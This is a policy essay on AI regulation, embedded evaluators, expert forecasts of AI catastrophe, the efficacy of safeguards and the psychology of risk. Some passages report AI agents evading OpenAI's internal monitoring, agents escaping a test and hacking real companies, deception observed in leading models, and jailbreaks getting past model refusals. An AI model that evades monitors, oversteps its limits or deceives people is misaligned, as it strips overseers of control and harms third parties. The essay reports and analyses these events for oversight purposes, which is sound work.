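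| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | State attorney general | Audits before 2028, power to block a model |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Military and national security uses |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report that compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills did not pass, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already publishes a safety framework therefore has little to change. The laws still have some value, because a company under commercial pressure can't quietly drop a promise that the law requires it to keep. But none of them sets a maximum level of risk for a model. An auditor in Illinois may be able to confirm that a company followed its framework, but not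 whether the framework was good enough.

Reporting rules also work only if companies notice their own incidents.

### What outside evaluators can see

OpenAI's monitoring shows how a company could miss misbehavior by its own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, so it might have had nothing to report if an agent had misbehaved during one. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

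Anthropic and OpenAI then gave outside evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI named four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

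METR has less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. An examiner works for a public authority, and a bank can't dismiss one. METR is a non-profit that has access because the companies invited it, and it can't order anyone to fix what it finds. Outsiders also can't check everything that METR sees. When METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was making AI progress, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers mostly had to trust METR's judgement.

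Even so, the access soon led METR to conclude that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Without someone inside the company, the August report would probably still be the best public evidence. The finding also reached Lifland and colleagues, who revised their timelines and called for a pause within the month.

### Congress after the September warnings

A researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, and the warnings that followed it, alarmed many members of Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of them, mostly Democrats, were calling for urgent action within days, but that nobody had much of a plan. Some Democrats weren't alarmed. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of the researcher, "I think he's wrong", and added that people usually lose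 credibility by making extreme predictions.

Congress had dozens of bills to choose from that would regulate or promote the AI industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some responded to an accident in which OpenAI's agents hacked other companies. In July, after the hack, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Their bill would also require powerful models to have an off switch that a person can operate. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol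 Hill*).

The broadest proposal was the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the states do. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the override could reach all three state laws on frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. In July the bill's sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as requiring audits and transparency reports.

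People who agreed that Congress should act could still oppose the leading bill. Someone worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer three modest state laws that were already enacted to a modest federal law that cancelled them.

Republican leaders mostly doubted that Congress needed to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He thought a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't expect any solution to reach a vote in the time available.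 Several senators said their party didn't discuss AI regulation in any depth at a policy lunch.

Stan (2026), in *Action, not vacation*, reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson on 16 September to cancel the seven-week midterm election recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the most drastic bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department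 would work with the State Department on an international ban.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. This ban could be the hardest part of the bill to apply, because researchers have already observed deception in leading models. Depending on how strictly it is read, the ban might cover systems that millions of people use now or almost nothing. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

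The elections changed who would control Congress but not who was president. On 19 November, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would let states adopt stronger rules, which avoids the main complaint about the Obernolte and Trahan draft. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

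On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper told his party's leaders in a letter that the Senate was acting too slowly. In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked for a plan ready on the first day of the new Congress and suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) confirms that Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress. They were still arguing for quick rules in early December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

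Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least eleven Republicans. A bill with Republican sponsors has a better chance than the Sanders and Casar bill, but Trump's views on guardrails may matter more than either party's enthusiasm for them.

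### Talks between countries

Agreement between governments has been even slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) explains that experts have two years to draw up a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

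The weapons talks have taken 13 years to produce a decision to begin drafting, as long as it took to get from the first warning about CFCs to a signed treaty. This precedent is discouraging but probably close to the worst case, because armies want these weapons and the talks run by consensus, which lets a single country hold up everyone else. Scher and colleagues would start with an agreement between the United States and China, which could then ask other countries to join.

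It is unclear whether the United States and China want an agreement. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. According to Roll Call, he also told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that is in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, so monitoring alone wouldn't make him slow down. Other American politicians wanted a deal, including Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

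### Who could stop a model

If an evaluator found something alarming in a model, the three states could fine a company that hid it, but none could order the company to withdraw the model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for the rules to apply.

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power only covers the European market, so a company could leave Europe and keep running the model elsewhere. Its departure would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse, but not from a system that had escaped its developer's control.

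The US government has shown that it can act without a new law. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, it issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This gives some support to Trump's claim that the government already has tremendous power over AI companies. But export controls are poorly suited to many of the dangers. They keep technology away from foreigners, which helps against a hostile state but not against an American criminal or the model itself. A directive about two named models also sets no standard for other developers.

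Even a clear rule can be evaded. At a Senate hearing in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had got the company's high-powered AI chips into China, according to the Associated Press. Such smuggling is a problem for every plan that relies on counting chips, including the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

Much of the execution therefore depends on the companies. OpenAI voluntarily paused training after its agents hacked other firms, but no authority was responsible for deciding when it could resume. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act and the shutdown power in Lieu and Moran's bill would fill this gap, but neither bill is law.

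### What changes while a law waits

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI can change in that time. In it, METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to do them.

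If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in a year, which is roughly a tenfold increase. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so after another year at this pace they would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The table applies the same calculation to other delays.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
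|---|---|---|---|
| New York's deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 0.03 | 2% |
| California's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 0.14 | 10% |
| SB 53, from signing to effect | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| September's warnings to the new Congress | 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| RAISE Act, from signing to effect | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| SB 315, from signing to the first audits | About 17 months | 4.7 | 26 times |
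| Time allowed for the UN weapons text | 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

Once a reporting rule is in force, it can easily keep up with the pace of AI development, but making the rule is slow. Legislators can make this process much faster when they want to. California's SB 53, for example, took effect three months after the governor signed it. A longer wait can be justified because regulators need time to hire staff and companies need time to comply, but waiting is riskier for AI than it was for seat belts or food labels.

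Risk doesn't necessarily rise tenfold when AI models can complete tasks ten times as long. A model that can complete a seven-week programming task half the time may still be too unreliable to run a long attack, in which one mistake could expose it. It may provide no new information about biology. It may also behave more safely than its predecessor, or its developer may guard it more carefully. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Risk could therefore stay flat through several doublings of task length and then jump when a model crosses some threshold, or it could fall. Similarly, a law doesn't lose nine tenths of its value because models have improved, since a duty to report incidents applies to strong and weak models alike.

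The calculation is more useful for judging how quickly evidence goes out of date. A legislator who commissions a study of what AI can do, waits a year for the results and then spends a year on a bill will be writing rules for models about a hundredfold behind those in use when the bill passes. Rules that require companies to assess whatever they have built go out of date more slowly than rules that name a particular ability or test. This may be a point in favour of the mild state laws. The doubling time could also change. Capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to METR's title, so officials may not learn of a change promptly.

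### Forecasts of a restricted release

Experts on the LEAP panel expect governments to use stronger powers eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that one of them would do so by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On these figures, if none has done so by 2028, the chance that one will by 2030 is about one in three (25 of the remaining 75 percentage points).

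Those who expected an early restriction thought dangerous capabilities had already arrived, and cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence. They saw the European Commission's new Article 93 powers as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later date thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. They also pointed out that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and rarely what a company may publish.

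The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the export-control directive. The directive didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. It still makes an early restriction look more likely, since a government willing to cut off access to released models might well restrict the next one before its release. The panel also answered before OpenAI's accident, the September warnings and the midterms. If the institute asked again today, the figures for 2028 would probably be higher.

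A forecaster could give a low probability here and still think well of institutions. If a company holds back a dangerous model, the government doesn't need to restrict it, and the question would resolve as no even though people had handled the danger well. The question could also resolve as yes because a government restricted a harmless model for political reasons, even if it missed a dangerous one.

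### What optimists and pessimists can claim

An optimist can fairly claim that institutions responded to a warning event without waiting for mass deaths. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July, and nobody is known to have died. Members of Congress proposed a shutdown power the same month, and by mid-November evaluators were working inside both leading companies. The effort in Congress is also partly bipartisan, with Republicans sponsoring several of the main bills. Three months is a short time for a legislature, and the members who asked for votes in September will be in the majority in January.

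The pessimist can answer that these warnings were about as clear as warnings get before a disaster. An AI system had broken out of a test and attacked real companies, and employees of a leading developer were saying publicly that the technology could kill everyone. The House still adjourned on schedule. Since July, no American authority has gained a new legal power to stop a dangerous model. The most impressive item on the optimist's list, the evaluators' access, depends on permission from the companies they evaluate.

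Neither can show how governments would handle a direct conflict, in which officials wanted to halt an important model and its developer refused. The June directive is the closest case so far, but it affected one company that had already been more willing than most to hold its models back. It therefore offers little evidence of what would happen if a developer fought such an order in court, or if the government itself depended on the model.

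## How much experts expect safeguards to reduce the risk

Researchers can measure forecasters' confidence in safeguards fairly directly by asking for two forecasts of the same disaster, one with the safeguards and one without. The difference is the safeguards' expected efficacy, or how much they would lower the risk if people used them. Efficacy is separate from adoption, the chance that people will use them, so a forecaster can think that a safeguard would work very well but that no government will ever require it.

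### Two scenarios for 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues collected forecasts from 272 experts between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number who rated each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

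For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The number of risks they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm fell from 18 under business as usual to five with those efforts, but they put none of the 24 below 5%. The table gives the figures for five of the leading risks.

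| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI acting against human goals | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

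The experts expected fairly ordinary measures to remove around half of the risk. They expected the largest proportional drop for competition, which is surprising because a race discourages companies and governments from taking precautions. The scenario may explain this, since experts had to assume that organisations and governments make an effort, and that assumption already solves much of the problem.

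The experts were less hopeful about concentration of power. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%, at 12% and 11%, and safety testing would do little to reduce any of these three risks.

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they thought a more specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to experts. But one expert may have imagined a voluntary code of conduct while another imagined compulsory licences, so two people who gave the same pair of forecasts might disagree completely about which policies would work.

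### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Experts on the LEAP panel gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, far below the Delphi study's figure of 21.5% for a single risk. Most of the difference probably comes from the Delphi study's much lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study also counted outcomes such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, instructed experts to rate severity by the highest level reached in any of ten kinds of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) put the chance of the leading dangers at about 20% and described the harm as one "that could kill millions". Readers could easily have taken this as a forecast of deaths, although financial losses alone would have been enough for an outcome to count.

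The question also asked about harm over five years and didn't clearly require a single event, so fraud that cost $20 billion a year might qualify. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

One person could consistently give both 21.5% and 0.3% if they believed that about one in 70 disasters large enough to count in the Delphi study would kill a tenth of humanity.

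The threshold may not fully explain the difference, though. The LEAP experts' answers to the Forecasting Research Institute imply about a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi forecast for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

The Delphi experts assumed business as usual, and they could also count harms such as a surveillance state. Their forecasts are means, whereas the LEAP forecasts are medians. The Delphi experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Dividing 100 points among five levels may also push answers up, since anyone who uses whole points can't express a probability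 between zero and 1%.

The 24 risks also can't be combined as if they were separate and independent. A biological weapon designed with AI could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the same war or reckless company could cause several of the harms at once. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but these risks aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring a high one.

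### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, specified the safeguards much more precisely. It summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

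The experts then considered what would happen if AI reached various levels of ability. Their median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

For the influenza scenario, the institute also asked about two sets of safeguards. AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and check for suspicious orders. With both in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

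The experts' median forecasts were that AI would add 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk (1.25 − 0.3) and that the safeguards would remove 0.85 points (1.25 − 0.4). That is about 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total risk, which includes epidemics people could cause without AI. Because these percentages are calculated from medians, they describe the group only roughly.

Even 68% is well above the 43% that the Delphi experts expected for weapons and cyberattacks. The difference makes sense because the biology experts were judging specific measures against a specific danger, and one of those measures was a legal requirement. The Delphi experts also had to consider attackers with a state's resources, who may not need to order anything from a commercial supplier.

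Model safeguards and DNA screening may not be equally reliable. Scale AI reports that in its own study of non-experts using AI, model safeguards posed no meaningful barrier to nearly 90% of participants. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that compulsory DNA screening may hold up better than model refusals as coding agents improve, though it recommends using both. Software can't turn a design into a virus without physical materials, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

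The size of the risk is less certain than the benefit of the safeguards. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied that the annual risk was already 1.5%.

But a later laboratory trial found that AI helped beginners less than forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A panel of 77 forecasters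 had given median predictions of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet-only group.

After learning the results, forecasters in this panel lowered their median estimate of a similar outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast would be 1.3% if half of the participants in a later trial succeeded, close to the 1.25% that the earlier study's experts gave for a scenario in which AI helps half of non-experts make influenza. The two panels seem to agree about how dangerous such an ability would be. It is much harder to tell when AI has it, because a model can pass a virology test long before it can help a beginner in a laboratory.

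### Asking AI models about policy

The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper for AIRO, its dashboard of forecasts by AI models, includes preliminary forecasts that assume different policies. The paper uses an advantage AI models have over people, who get tired of answering the same question under dozens of different assumptions.

Researchers could use these forecasts to separate questions that the human studies combine, for example by asking a model about DNA screening alone, then jailbreak protection alone, then both with half of companies complying. They could also easily check the answers for consistency, since a model's forecasts with and without a policy, weighted by the chance of adoption, should average to its overall forecast.

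AIRO already makes this kind of comparison for AI progress. In September 2026, each model made a forecast assuming that progress over the next six months would be faster, at the 75th percentile of its own expectations. This raised the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

Policy is probably harder for AI models to forecast than progress. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Consistency wouldn't show that a model's forecasts are accurate, because perfectly consistent answers can all be wrong.

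### Efficacy and adoption

A very effective safeguard barely lowers the overall risk if few people expect governments to adopt it. The forecasts in the biology study were 1.25%, and 0.4% with safeguards. If we assume that 1.25% is the risk with no safeguards at all, and that there is only a 10% chance governments and companies adopt them, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.4% + 0.9 × 1.25%, or 1.165%. This is only about 7% lower than 1.25%, although the safeguards would cut the risk by 68% if adopted.

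The next table adds a case in which safeguards are adopted, but companies comply so unevenly that the safeguards provide only 60% of their full benefit. The 60% and the chances of adoption are invented.

| Chance of adoption | Overall risk with full compliance | Overall risk with 60% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40% | 0.74% |
| 50% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 1.17% | 1.20% |

The biology experts' 0.4% goes in the top left corner of the table, where adoption is certain and everyone complies. The question describes measures that are already in place, so it is natural to picture them working, though respondents may have allowed for some evasion. Partial compliance could also leave more risk than the table shows. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer can go to the tenth. A rule that keeps new models' weights private also doesn't affect weights that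 people have already downloaded.

A policy's chance of adoption can matter more than its effectiveness when governments choose between policies. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 20%. A treaty that would remove 90% of that risk but has a 5% chance of adoption lowers the expected risk by 0.9 percentage points. A modest rule that would remove 10% but has a 90% chance of adoption lowers it by 1.8 points, twice as much. The treaty may still be worth pursuing, because governments could adopt both, and a campaign that raised the treaty's chance of adoption from 5% to 15% would lower the expected risk by another 1.8 points.

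Few studies estimate both how likely a policy is to be adopted and how well it would work. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for both in their question about American AI policies. Judging by the group medians, the concerned forecasters put the risk 35% lower if the policies were adopted, and the sceptics put it 29% lower. Although their forecasts of the risk were very different, the two groups expected the policies to reduce it by similar proportions.

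The concerned group's forecast was 9.8 percentage points lower with adoption than without it. If a concerned forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of adoption from that group's 36% to the sceptics' 50%, their overall forecast would fall by 0.14 × 9.8, or about 1.4 points. Raising the estimate from 36% to 100% would lower the forecast by about 6 points.

The LEAP experts gave even odds that a major government will restrict an AI release by 2030. That forecast can't supply what the other studies are missing, because a government could restrict a model without screening DNA orders, or do the reverse.

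Estimates of adoption may also be the least reliable part of the calculation. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. These are only one person's predictions, but political outcomes are generally harder to forecast. A forecaster can extend a trend in computing power, whereas a safety law may depend on a single election or accident.

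### What the comparison leaves out

The first calculation used 1.25% as the risk with no safeguards, but the biology experts may have assumed that governments and companies would take some action. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that both safeguards would be in place. The risk without them would then have to be 1.61%, because 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.7 × 1.61% is about 1.25%. Adopting both would reduce the risk by 1.21 percentage points instead of 0.85, so comparing the published figures would understate the safeguards' effect.

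The Delphi study avoids much of this problem by telling experts to assume no additional safeguards. But its business-as-usual forecasts are higher than the risk the experts expect overall, unless they are certain that nobody will add safeguards. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Someone with that view might give a high forecast under business as usual and a low one overall.

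A different problem arises because governments don't adopt safeguards at random. They are more likely to act when AI already looks dangerous, so learning that a government has acted can be a bad sign. An invented example shows how misleading this can be:

- AI has an even chance of turning out very dangerous or fairly safe. Without safeguards, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is very dangerous and 2% if it is fairly safe.
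- Governments have an 80% chance of adopting safeguards if AI is very dangerous and a 20% chance if it is fairly safe.
- The safeguards halve the risk in either case.

Suppose safeguards halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% if AI is very dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it isn't. Suppose also that AI has an 80% chance of being very dangerous if governments adopt the safeguards, but a 20% chance if they don't, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is greater. The risk is then 8.2% if governments adopt the safeguards (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) and 5.6% if they don't (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%), even though the safeguards always help. A forecaster who correctly estimated the risk if governments adopt the safeguards would therefore seem to think that the safeguards were harmful.

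This may have affected the answers that Rosenberg and colleagues collected, because they asked participants to update on real events. If so, participants thought the American policies were more effective than a reader would infer from the 35% and 29%. The Delphi experts were more likely to imagine the same world with and without extra effort, which is the right comparison for judging a policy. Researchers could prompt respondents to make this comparison by telling them that a government adopts the safeguards for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has turned out to be.

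In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an independent or government agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster within one, three, six or twelve months if a company released a particular model. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation, even if no one had yet demonstrated the danger.

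This question is much clearer than asking what "pragmatic" efforts would achieve, and the forecasters would have better evidence than outside experts do. But companies would have to open their records, and a government would have to commit to acting on a probability. The proposal might be very effective and still have little chance of adoption.

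## How emotion and vivid stories affect judgements of AI risk

Nobody can look up how often AI catastrophes happen, so people who judge the risk rely partly on how the danger makes them feel and how easily they can picture it. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, draw on clinical, physiological and other research to argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it. Liking and hope can distort judgement as well as fear, and many of the best-known experiments study both positive and negative feelings. The research is therefore relevant to low forecasts as well as high ones, though optimists sometimes use it to dismiss high forecasts as products of fear.

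### Dread

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his co-workers asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary and controllable they were. Two clusters of qualities accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. The first was dread, which people feel about a hazard that seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. The second was how unknown a hazard is, meaning how new, hard to observe and poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts judged risk more by deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, American students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous and experts ranked it twentieth.

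An AI catastrophe would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so people are likely to feel strongly about it, but those feelings aren't necessarily mistaken. Experts usually judge a risk by its deaths per year. That measure works badly here, because an event that has never happened has caused no deaths, however likely it is to happen next year.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern. This pattern fits nuclear power better than AI, since the LEAP experts gave a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 a much higher probability than the public did.

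### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use the word "affect" for the sense that something is good or bad. According to the affect heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by this overall feeling, so those who like it think it is useful and safe, and those who dislike it think the opposite.

Very risky activities tend to have large benefits, because people would otherwise have banned or abandoned them. Yet people tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether feelings explain this difference.

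In the first, 54 students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. Hurried students should rely more on feeling, so their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed. The average correlation was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the rest, where −1 means that a student always rated the more beneficial item as less risky. The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline statistically significant.

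The second experiment is more convincing because it changed what people knew. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any benefits.

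The effect was only a tendency. Only half of the attempts to change a rating succeeded. When an attempt succeeded, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and did not change in the rest.

The heuristic could also affect judgements of AI, though Finucane and colleagues didn't ask about it. Someone who finds a chatbot delightful may conclude that AI is unlikely to escape human control, while someone who resents the local data centre or its owners' wealth may conclude that it probably will. Neither feeling helps much in judging whether people could control a system far more capable than today's.

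### Neglect of probability

Strong feelings can also make people give too little weight to how likely an outcome is. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were as follows.

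| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents. People offered 70 times as much. They also offered too much to avoid a small chance of losing money, but only by a factor of about five.

Hope had a similar effect. People preferred cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were certain to get their choice, but preferred the kiss when their chance of getting either was only 1%. A small chance that AI will cure every disease could therefore sway people as much as a small chance that it will kill everyone.

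These shocks were imaginary. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries that could give them real shocks, and they misjudged probabilities much as people in earlier studies had with money. This suggests that part of the original contrast came from asking people to imagine a feeling and put a price on it once.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the general pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he describes asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer.

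A tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Probability therefore seemed to matter less when the description was vivid, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was clearer that the tenfold increase only about doubled the average offer across all the students.

Outrage may affect judgements of risk even more than gore does. Sunstein cites research that compared nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in homes. People found nuclear waste much more threatening at the same level of risk, and outrage had about as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. An AI catastrophe would have identifiable companies behind it, some with very rich leaders, so the prospect would probably arouse more outrage than that of an equally likely asteroid impact.

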